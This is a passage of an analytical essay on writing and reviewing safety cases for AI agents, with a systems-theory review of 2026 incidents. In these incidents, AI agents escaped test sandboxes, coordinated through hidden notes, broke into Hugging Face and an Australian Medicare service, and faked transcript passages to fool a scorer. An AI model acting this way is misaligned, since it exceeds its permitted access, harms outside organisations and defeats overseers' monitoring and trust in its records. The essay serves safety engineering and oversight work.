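| Firewall condition in the policy (insurance) | Switching off the firewall would cost the developer its cover | The signed policy and the insurer's last inspection | Finance chief | The insurer sees much of the same evidence as the auditor | The policy lapses or excludes the current model |
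| Fault reporting (cultural) | Staff report failing controls | The share of logged violations that staff also reported | Chief executive | Deadlines and budgets affect every other row | That share drops, or a manager punishes someone for a report |

Each control's owner should be a person with the authority to repair it. If the table lists a committee, or someone who would need another department's permission to change the firewall, the safety case has the same gap Carlucci and colleagues found in the published frameworks.

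The table leaves out refusal training and the classifiers. The developer should still use both, but the tests of Astra didn't justify relying on either for this constraint. Leaving them out also makes the safety case last longer, because a newly discovered way to get past a classifier won't void it.

### The claims that the case can't lose

A reviewer can find the essential claims by removing them one at a time and checking whether the objective still follows. If the firewall fails, the gate still limits connections, but a single flaw in the gate would then give the agent access to the open internet. If the lists are wrong, neither control helps. The automatic block might detect a bulk transfer from a hospital's server but would probably miss a slow one.

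In engineering, a minimal cut set is the smallest set of failures that defeats a system. For the connection to a hospital, a wrong address in both lists is enough by itself to defeat the controls. Otherwise, the gate and the firewall must both fail. The developer should spend most of its effort on causes that need no second failure, then ask what could produce each pair of failures. Someone who took over the developer's cloud account might be able to change both the gate and the firewall, so the safety case should cover that account too.

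Sampling alone can't establish that the lists are accurate enough. If a checker examines 300 random entries and finds no mistakes, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are wrong. On a list of 20,000 entries, that still allows for almost 200 wrong ones. Shortening the list would help more than enlarging the sample. If each entry expired when its job ended, the list might contain only 500 addresses, and two people could check them all.

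Outside layers support the claim that controls are kept up after testing. An insurance policy, for example, may give the board a reason to believe that a firewall test from March still applies to the product in June. The policy pays only if the firewall was on, and the developer would lose its largest customers without cover, so a manager is unlikely to switch the firewall off to please one of them.

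Each step needs evidence. If the largest customers have never asked to see the policy, the second step fails and the condition adds little. Audits also need evidence. Illinois won't require one until 2028, so a safety case written before then can count only an audit the developer arranged itself. Fault reporting is probably the most useful of the three outside layers because staff can notice a disabled control the same day.

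A safety case can become false while every test result in it is still correct. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a control that was missing from a large amount of traffic. A claim that those filters covered every conversation would have been wrong however well they performed in tests. The coding agent's developer should therefore run a program that counts sessions without a working firewall and alerts the owner if there are any.

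### OpenAI's training cases

OpenAI's September guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, are organised around alignment, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they apply only to reinforcement learning and do not cover internal or external deployment. A product like the coding agent would need an additional safety case.

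Some of the guidelines would strengthen any safety case. Developers should keep agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can edit, and set limits on how often a model may recognise a test before the work has to stop. The programs that grade a model during training shouldn't have access to its step-by-step reasoning. Otherwise the model could learn to write reasoning that scores well, and monitors that read the reasoning would lose much of their value.

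The approval process is stricter than the one in OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, where the safety advisers can only recommend. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, says that several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review each case, and that any one of them should be able to veto the run. The managers responsible for the run should also answer for the case in their performance reviews. This gives them a personal reason to read it, but may tempt them to play down an incident.

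In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi calls the full version a good aspirational list but doubts that following all of it would be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about safety by enumeration, where a developer works through a list of risks and misses one that isn't on it. He also wants an attempted violation to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. The coding agent's developer should adopt that rule, because blocked attempts are the developer's best measure of how often the agent tries to get past the barriers.

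OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) extends the approach to deployment. During training, the company relies more on sandboxing and monitoring because it is less certain of the model's alignment. Alignment and system-level controls matter more once staff and customers give the model wider access. At each stage, OpenAI checks whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and reach.

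The post describes the combination as defence in depth. An argument that the layers are independent would also have to identify what they share. For instance, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. The defending and attacking models may then have the same blind spots, as Yang's AI judges did.

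Review of these decisions is mostly internal. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group "may" review them, with oversight from a committee of its foundation's board. In November, OpenAI also gave access to parts of its work to four outside organisations, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo's assignment is the closest to a review of a safety case. A team of six will spend four months testing these claims about whether OpenAI's models work against the company:

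- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert safeguards.
- Strong tests and simulated attacks don't bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

The claim about detection is more important than the claim about internal use, which depends on it. If monitors can't detect the reasoning, a record that shows no attempts may only mean that nobody noticed them. Apollo would do well to test detection first.

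Transluce will see some of OpenAI's safety-case documents while it examines the company's alignment tests. But thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, objects that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, and that the access falls well short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. The assessors have no access to Slack. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions, which is a good term because it at least lets readers tell when a conclusion rests on evidence that Apollo couldn't publish.

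### Anthropic's risk reports and Google DeepMind's framework

Anthropic published an early example in 2025 and presented it as roughly an "affirmative case" about the risk of its own models acting against people's wishes. It wrote that it knew of no such document from another frontier developer. Anthropic (2025) concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. An internal stress-testing team and METR reviewed the full text of the report and commented on whether the redactions were appropriate.

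A system card mostly reports tests and safeguards, so it can supply evidence for a safety case without making the argument. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic committed to writing a separate report on sabotage risk for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. It didn't want to depend on "difficult and subjective assessments of model capabilities" to decide when a report was necessary. The rule is sensible because it avoids the incentive to find that a model falls just below a threshold, an incentive that weakened Anthropic's old pause pledge.

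Anthropic says the resulting report on Opus 4.6 excludes threats in which people's harmful intentions play a central role. A similar report on the coding agent could cover the agent breaking into a hospital on its own, but it would leave out a customer telling the agent to do so. Someone has to check that another safety case covers misuse by the customer.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists informal monitoring by staff as they use its models, automatic review of past Claude Code sessions, checks on proposed code changes, security monitoring and reports from outside users. A colleague who finds a model's behaviour odd and a program that watches network traffic probably miss different things. The session review and the code checks may overlap much more if similar models do both, but we can't tell how much from a list of layers. A later report, apparently on Claude Mythos Preview, also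 counts changes to training environments and alignment assessments among the mitigations, and Anthropic still rated the risk as very low, though higher than before.

Outside reviewers don't always accept the argument. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risk of models automating AI research. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR criticized the sample size and the wording and framing of the questions, and noted that it is hard to get accurate answers to such surveys. It concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

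That verdict means the survey gave readers no good reason to think the risk was low, not that the risk was high. A review should be able to produce this kind of finding. METR (2026) reports that it had also seen confidential material for its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, including an unredacted version.

Anthropic's August report apparently had no such review. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi points out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can order one but hadn't done so. He also finds it odd that Anthropic's report leaves cyberattacks out of its core threats. A safety case for the coding agent that used the same list of threats would omit the agent's main hazard.

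The August report also shows why a reviewer should compare each objective with its previous version. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous people. According to The Next Web, it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, and the report finds that Anthropic's models may give significant help but don't meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better, but a reader who saw only the August conclusion wouldn't know that the models might have met the old threshold.

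Feakins and colleagues note that Google DeepMind includes safety cases in its safety framework. A framework is a plan for all of a company's models. Buhl and colleagues, who cite DeepMind's 2024 version among others, describe such frameworks as covering dangerous capabilities, thresholds, measurements and possible safeguards. A safety case must also justify the thresholds for a particular system. To judge a Google product, a reviewer would need that product's own safety case, stating which layers it relies on, what they share and who checked them.

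### The Nimrod objection

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found that the people who prepared the aircraft's recent safety case had assumed it was safe because it had flown successfully for decades. They treated the case as paperwork and left many hazards unresolved, and an independent adviser approved their work.

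Leveson cites the inquiry in her criticism of safety cases. If a company asks engineers to show that a finished design is safe, they will look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. Late changes are also expensive, so everyone has another reason not to find a hazard. She would rather engineers look for hazards while they can still change the design.

Feakins and colleagues defend safety cases but think AI researchers use the term without following enough of the established practice. In established industries, a case begins with the first design work and continues until the system is retired, but most AI cases concentrate on the decision to deploy. Feakins and colleagues give the example of aircraft engines, which are safe because of careful decisions throughout development, not merely because test aircraft haven't crashed. They warn of "paper safety", in which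 a case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company had already decided.

They also object to separate safety cases for stages such as pretraining, because a decision at one stage affects the others. OpenAI's guidelines are open to this criticism. Although the guidelines begin earlier than many AI safety cases, a training case that stops at deployment could miss a weakness that matters only when customers give the model new tools.

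The engine comparison is less convincing for the model itself. An engineer can explain which design choice keeps a turbine blade from breaking, but nobody can yet say which training decision will keep Astra out of a hospital's network, so AI developers have to depend more on tests. The comparison is much more convincing for the gate, the firewall and the keys. Engineers design these in the ordinary way, so the coding agent's developer has no good reason to leave that part of the case until the end.

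Starting with the hazard analysis answers much of Leveson's objection. In STPA, analysts ask how each control action could be unsafe, so they are looking for problems from the start. If the safety team finds the shared address list before launch, it can change the design and record both the problem and the fix in the safety case. Reviewers should be suspicious of a safety case if its hazard analysis led to no changes.

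Written counter-arguments help reduce confirmation bias. OpenAI's guidelines include dissents in the form of pre-mortems, in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain why. For the coding agent, a good dissenter might point out that a customer's test server can have its own internet connection. The agent could log in to the server, which is on both lists, and use it to reach a hospital. The gate and the firewall would not stop this, because only permitted traffic would pass through them.

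This is a serious gap in the worked case. The connection claim covers only where the session connects, not where the agent can go from there. The developer could close the gap by accepting only customer systems with no outgoing connections of their own, and by testing this before each job. If too many customers refused, the developer would have to narrow the product or accept a weaker objective. Either way, the board would know about the problem before approving the launch.

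Some researchers have proposed writing a separate "risk case" to argue against the safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Putting the strongest objections next to the relevant claims also seems better in practice, because the people who answer for a claim then have to answer the objection.

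Independent review is a weaker remedy than it sounds, since even the Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser. METR's criticism of Anthropic shows that an outsider can reach an unwelcome conclusion and publish it. But the developer largely decides what outsiders may see, and the trust's decision not to seek a review in August shows that review can be optional. Reviewers also need enough time to repeat some of the tests, because if they only read the document, they'll mostly judge the quality of the writing.

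None of these remedies deals with a model that behaves well because it has recognised a test, or with an ability that nobody thought to test for. Buhl and colleagues also acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases make systems safer, although they add that practitioners mostly consider them effective. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases harm people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. He may be right about a case written to win approval. But a board still has to decide what to conclude from the evidence, and it will probably decide better if the reasoning is written down so that opponents can challenge it.

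### Questions for the reviewer

The order of the questions matters because a case with the wrong scope or objective fails even if the later answers are good. A reviewer who gets a failing answer should send the case back before spending weeks on the test results.

1. Exactly which product does the case cover? "Our coding agent" is a failing answer, because the model and its permissions may change next month. So is a scope that leaves out the riskiest customers without naming the case that covers them.
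2. What result counts as safe enough, and has it changed? The case fails if the objective is "industry-leading safeguards", or if someone relaxed a threshold shortly before the launch and the authors don't report how the model did against the old one.
3. What did the hazard analysis change? An analysis that began after the company had announced a launch date, and led to no change in the design, was probably paperwork.
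4. Why does each piece of evidence support its claim? A high test score is a failing answer if nobody can explain how the test resembles a customer's session, or whether the model recognised it as a test.
5. Which claim would defeat the case if it were false? "None, because we have defence in depth" is the worst answer here. For the coding agent, the authors should immediately name the accuracy of the lists.
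6. What could make several protections fail together? The authors fail if they multiply separate miss rates, or if they offer different suppliers as proof of independence without testing the protections together.
7. What is the best argument against the case? A weak objection that the authors dismiss in a sentence is a failing answer. The reviewer should ask to speak to whoever disagreed most strongly with the launch.
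8. What event would void the case, and who would notice it? "We review it every year" fails for a product whose model changes every few months. The answer should name an alert for each voiding event and a person who receives it.
9. What has the reviewer not been able to see? If the developer withheld the raw logs, the reviewer can't confirm a claim that depends on them and should write that in the verdict.
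10. Who can refuse the launch, and what happens to the product if they do? The process fails if the only person who can refuse is an executive whose bonus depends on the launch date, or if customers already have the agent while the review is still under way.

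## Testing the layers against the incidents of 2026

A reviewer can also compare a safety case with past accidents. In 2026, AI agents broke into computers at several organisations, and the published investigations describe many of the controls around the agents. CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), the companion method to STPA, helps an analyst work out why such controls fell short.

### How CAST works

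In CAST, the analyst first establishes the events and the safety constraint they violated. For each controller, from a piece of software up to a regulator, the analyst asks what it was responsible for, what information it had, and why its action seemed reasonable at the time. Finally, the analyst looks for causes that affected several controllers, such as a missing line of communication. According to *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for tracing harm caused by groups of AI agents, CAST analysts deliberately ask why and how an accident happened, not who was at fault.

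In the Moerdijk explosion, operators added heat to a reactor that was already too hot. An investigator could have stopped there, but Leveson asks why they did it and points to problems that disciplining them would not have fixed. Their instructions were incomplete. Operators without the necessary experience had written them, and no safety expert had reviewed them. Managers had assigned people who lacked the qualifications listed in the plant's own safety report. The changed catalyst had already caused similar incidents at other Shell plants, but Moerdijk's hazard analysts still believed that no reaction was possible. Dutch inspectors, who were short of resources, left the company to find its own shortcomings.

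Leveson can only guess at some of the managers' reasons, because the original investigators never asked for them. Carnegie Mellon SEI's *Applications of CAST to Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (2025) covers earlier AI incidents, but nobody seems to have published a CAST analysis of the Hugging Face breach, so the reading below is original. It has the same limit as Leveson's analysis, because it relies on published reports, without interviews with the staff involved.

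### Two months of warnings

In July, OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. It had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, except the date Hugging Face cut the agents off, which comes from Hugging Face's timeline as cited by the blogger Philipp Dubach.

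| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12–13 May | Began leaving notes for one another in a shared service that supplies software packages | Nothing known |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the service | An OpenAI team saw some of the notes and the forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Scanned the research network | On-call staff traced an alert to the hacking test and decided not to stop it |
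| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service, which they had by then taken over | Responders discovered the takeover and shut the service down |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Nothing known |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the breach, and OpenAI called to ask whether its own data was affected |
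| 19–20 July | Took over part of OpenAI's own cloud systems | OpenAI's staff investigated an alert, stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |

The best outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) of METR and Redwood Research. It estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board. But over 90% of the 533 agents active on it once the attack was under way quickly joined in.

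The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. They found that the agents had accessed no customer content except five datasets, apparently related to hacking benchmarks. The agents could have done far more damage with the access they had, so we can infer little from the small loss about the strength of the controls.

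The accounts differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI concluded that the agents were looking for solutions to copy, and Hugging Face's investigators thought so too. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Their explanation fits better with many of the agents' existing belief that their tasks were impossible. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 have not been solved by any model, and those made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hiding the solutions better wouldn't have prevented the attack, but removing the impossible tasks might have.

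OpenAI did nothing to end the attack while it was happening. By the morning of 12 July, many of the runs had finished, including those of the main coordinators, and the agents had found little that helped them fool the scorer. Activity had already dropped sharply when Hugging Face cut the agents off.

### The design controls

The test computers had no direct internet connection, and OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's first attempt to get out. But the agents needed software packages, which OpenAI supplied through a shared service. Once the agents had found flaws in the service, no independent barrier behind it stopped their traffic. Each agent had its own sandbox, but many jobs used the same login to the service, so the agents weren't isolated from each other and could leave notes without exploiting any flaw.

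OpenAI had left its usual cyber classifiers off to measure what the models could do at full strength. This is a good reason to remove a filter that blocks hacking, since the filter would also have blocked the test. It is a weaker reason to leave out two other safeguards that OpenAI's customers get: standing instructions that tell the model to stay within bounds, and a second model that automatically reviews commands requiring extra permissions.

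After the breach, OpenAI tested whether these safeguards would have helped. In preliminary experiments, its product software and standing instructions made the models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside the task. The automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recorded run that OpenAI checked. OpenAI ran these experiments itself, knowing what the attack looked like, so the results probably overstate the protection. Still, AISI saw a similarly large effect from clearer instructions in its simulation with Astra.

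Training had also encouraged the behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the website had no way to set it. The agent gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time. The grader had no information about how the agent had reached the result, so it rewarded the violation. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the research model's training runs.

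### The operational controls

OpenAI's staff had three chances to stop the agents before the breach. On 27 June, they probably thought it was reasonable to let the test continue. The alert was about agents scanning a network, which is what agents in a hacking test are supposed to do, and the staff may have believed the test was confined to a closed environment. OpenAI hasn't published their reasons, so this is a guess.

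By 5 July, responders knew that agents had taken over the package service. They rebuilt it within a day, removed the shared login from new jobs, blocked the flawed functions and reported the flaw to the service's maker. These were sensible repairs to one component. But the incident response leaders still didn't understand that agents were working together through a message board, although another team had seen it in May. OpenAI restarted the tests, and within about a day the agents had reached the internet through a different flaw.

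A leader who knew only about the broken service could reasonably think the repair had made it safe to restart, but one who also knew about the board would have had reason to ask what else the agents had learned from each other. The missing feedback may have had an innocent cause. OpenAI explains that new kinds of agent behaviour don't always fit its categories of safety and security incidents, so the team that saw the notes may not have known whom to tell. Its new procedure lists unauthorised coordination between agents as a reason to escalate and will specify who can stop the work.

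OpenAI's misalignment monitors could have provided this feedback, but they weren't running on these tests.

Hugging Face had better operational controls than OpenAI. It caught and contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack a week after it ended, when its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and called Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its records contained the name of an OpenAI server.

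Other companies' safety controls hindered Hugging Face's investigation. SMARTmania's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely*, an article from a Czech technology site, reports that the first commercial models Hugging Face tried refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company eventually used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese lab Z.ai, on its own computers. Hugging Face now advises companies to have a capable self-hosted model ready before an attack. Developers could also let vetted incident responders use a less restricted model, provided the vetting takes hours rather than weeks.

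Monitoring also depends on records that an agent can't alter. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small faked passages, in which the recorded command differed from the one the agent had run. The agents faked these passages to fool the scorer and showed no sign of trying to fool people. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. These accounts could both be true if the graders and monitors use a different copy of the records. Wijk and colleagues hadn't seen OpenAI's report when they published theirs.

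Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. A developer should keep such credentials where the monitored systems can't reach them.

Outsiders have confirmed only part of this account. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and received over a thousand unredacted transcripts. They focused on the week of the attack, and OpenAI's investigation and repairs were outside their scope. Information about the missed warnings, which a CAST analyst needs most, comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

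### What regulators, insurers and staff did

In 2025, California Attorney General Rob Bonta signed a binding agreement with OpenAI as part of the company's restructuring. It required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). It is not publicly known whether the committee examined the research model before the tests, but a review limited to models intended for release would not have covered it.

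After the breach, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and a coalition of attorneys general demanded more information (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and sued OpenAI on 16 November. He claims that it created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law.

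The lawsuit makes two new allegations, which no court has tested. California says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. These were not necessarily successful attacks. The state also says a model in training reached an outside chatbot on 20 September. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but according to the complaint the run continued for another two hours before reviewers intervened.

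OpenAI reported that a person began reviewing that day's alert three minutes after the monitors raised it. This could also be true, because the run could have continued after the review began. At 10 actions a minute, an agent can take 1,200 actions in two hours, so a safety case should state the time until the agent stops, not the time until someone looks at the alert.

California is seeking a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count violations differently, but the penalty would probably matter much less than the order California wants requiring OpenAI to change its practices. OpenAI told NPR that the suit seems to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (*California sues OpenAI over hacking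 risks*, 2026).

OpenAI names lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike among those who helped it respond to the breach, but no insurer. Nothing published shows that an insurer inspected the test environment or changed its terms afterwards.

In TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, Bonta calls the attack "the predictable result" of a culture at OpenAI that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of discouraging staff from speaking up. Restarting the tests two days after discovering a takeover is consistent with pressure to keep working, but staff might also have done so because they thought they had fixed the problem. Interviews could distinguish between these explanations, but the lawsuit gives everyone involved a reason to say as little as possible. AUDITA is meant to provide a single tamper-proof record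 for both a blame-free inquiry and a court case. Such a record might settle what the agents did, but it wouldn't reveal what the on-call staff were thinking.

### Causes that ran through the structure

Three causes seem most important across the controllers. OpenAI gave some of its most capable agents fewer safeguards than it gave its customers' agents because it treated the test environment as safe. It relied on that environment's isolation even after agents had shown they could get out. The people who saw strange behaviour, repaired the service and could stop the tests were in separate groups, and each group knew a different part of what was happening.

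An engineer thinking in terms of barriers would also find some of this. OpenAI's main security lesson is that companies need several independent controls, and a second barrier behind the package service might well have prevented the breach. But the engineer might overlook the training rewards, the impossible tasks and the decision to restart. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

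CAST can miss causes outside the boundary the analyst draws. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on lessons from earlier disasters, cautions that an analysis using STAMP is valid only within that boundary, and that a very detailed one can easily be mistaken for proof of safety. The analysis above, for example, leaves the package service's maker outside the boundary. An analyst who included the maker would also ask why the service had several serious flaws that nobody had found.

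### Anthropic, Irregular and the UK institute

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into real systems during tests. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that the evaluations were misconfigured and that the incidents dated back to April. On 9 September, Reuters reported a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude, in an article listed in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026).

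Two of the cases, as described in the AI Incident Database, ended very differently. In a test that Anthropic ran with Irregular, a research model couldn't reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 targets on the real internet and broke into a company's application. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real. In the other case, a model published a malicious software package that was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to go further into the company's network.

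The first model stopped, which is some evidence that training can limit the damage when isolation fails. But it stopped only after breaking in, and the other model kept going, so neither outcome would justify leaving out a network barrier.

Irregular was also the contractor in the incidents involving Meta's and Google's models. Meta has said that its AI hacked into real systems during pre-release testing. A contractor that sets up tests for several developers can become a common cause of failure, because the same mistake in a test environment may affect all of them. It can also get a fix to all of them quickly. According to the references in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), Irregular published its findings and plans on 14 August.

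AISI's July runs, in which agents attacked real targets, differ in that the institute had given the agents live internet access. AISI is a public body with no product to sell, yet it made much the same mistake as the companies, so commercial pressure can't fully explain these incidents. Testers at both AISI and the companies seem to have assumed that an agent would stay within an exercise because they had asked it to do nothing else.

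### The Australian Medicare portal

One of the more serious cases began in June with a harmless question. During training, OpenAI asked an experimental model how much public money the Australian state of Victoria spends per person on medicines for skin conditions. According to SMARTmania, the model failed to find the figure, then gained non-public access to a Medicare statistics service, ran commands there and downloaded internal files and credentials. OpenAI says the model didn't reach patient records.

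The model entered the service on 18 June, and OpenAI told the Australian government 84 days later, on 10 September. Those 84 days include any time before OpenAI noticed, so they don't show how long the company knew before telling the government. But on 28 September it apologised and acknowledged that it should have shared its first findings sooner. Officials still need to know the total delay, because stolen credentials can be used until somebody cancels them.

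Some details are still in dispute. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization* cites a report of 25 September in The Record about growing doubts that an OpenAI agent had hacked the portal. OpenAI's apology three days later makes it hard to doubt that the model got in without permission. California's complaint mentions foreign government databases with sensitive health information. That sounds worse than OpenAI's version, but the model may not have read the health information in those databases. On 4 October, the list of affected Australian agencies grew from four to five. OpenAI is setting up a group of independent Australian experts to recommend better incident reporting and protection of government systems by the end of the year.

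This case weakens the explanation that agents break into computers because somebody put them in a hacking test. The Hugging Face agents, Anthropic's research model and the Medicare model were all unable to complete their tasks in the intended way. Three cases are too few to establish how often blocked agents turn to hacking, but they are a good reason to watch an agent closely after it gets blocked.

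### Which layers worked

| Event | What stopped or limited it | What was absent or too weak | What changed afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Operational: Hugging Face's staff cut access, after many runs had ended | Design: a second network barrier. Operational: monitoring of the agents' reasoning, escalation of early signs | Stricter isolation, wider monitoring, a pause in training, state lawsuit |
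| Anthropic's research model, with Irregular | Design: the model stopped when it recognised a real company | Design: isolation from the internet | Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused some training |
| Anthropic's malicious package | The package was available for only about an hour | Design: isolation from the internet | The same |
| Meta's and Google's models, with Irregular | Not known | Design, in Meta's case: isolation from real systems | Irregular published findings and plans |
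| AISI's live-internet runs | Not known | Design: network limits and classifiers | AISI published an incident report |
| Medicare portal | Not known | Design: limits on what the model could do at a public website. Operational: prompt notice to the victim | Apology, expert group |
| OpenAI's model in training, 20 September | Operational: monitors raised an alert, and reviewers stopped the run | Operational: an automatic stop | Repairs, offline training, automatic stops |

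No regulator or insurer appears in the second column. Their absence is weak evidence against those layers, because nobody can list the incidents that a law or policy prevented.

The September case is the best test of OpenAI's repairs. Detection took minutes, compared with more than a week for the Hugging Face breach. But a model still reached the internet through a configuration mistake, after two months of work on isolation.

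### What the published cases can't show

Disclosed incidents are not a representative sample. If California's figures are right, OpenAI had disclosed only about a third of the incidents in which it lost control of its agents. The company may have disclosed the most serious ones, or those outsiders were likely to discover anyway. Developers that monitor less will also have fewer incidents to disclose.

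The table also makes controls look worse than they are, because it leaves out the attempts they stopped. If a firewall blocked 9,990 of 10,000 forbidden connections, a list of incidents would include only the ten that got through. The other 9,990 could be found only in the developer's logs.

Nearly all of these cases arose in testing or training, where developers often switch safeguards off and keep detailed records. The rates may be much lower for a product with full safeguards. But customers' agents work in places the developer can't see, and a customer whose agent breaks into a stranger's server has little reason to announce it. The lack of published cases from ordinary use is therefore only weak evidence that such cases are rare.

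### Replaying the cases on the coding agent

The measures in the coding agent's safety case would have stopped some of these problems. OpenAI's agents took over their package service. An agent that did the same to the developer's copy of the software libraries would still be unable to escape, because that copy has no internet connection.

But the safety case contains no claim that sessions can't communicate with each other. The developer should test whether one session can leave anything in the library copy, or in any other shared service, that another can read. If it can, agents in a thousand sessions that each look harmless could combine what they learn. The automatic block also needs records from outside the agent's virtual machine, since an agent might alter the records inside it.

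The Medicare case is harder. If a customer registered a public statistics website, the gate and the firewall would let the agent connect, and only the purpose claim would rule out a break-in. Session keys wouldn't enforce that claim, because a public website doesn't require a key. The developer could route the agent's requests to public websites through a separate program that fetches only published pages and suspends the session if the agent asks for anything else.

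The developer should also reward the agent in training for reporting that a job is impossible, so that it has an acceptable way to give up. A long series of failed attempts should trigger an alert even if each attempt is allowed.

Finally, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent was attacking it but not whose agent it was. The developer could publish the network addresses its agents use, so that a hospital technician who finds one in a log knows whom to call.
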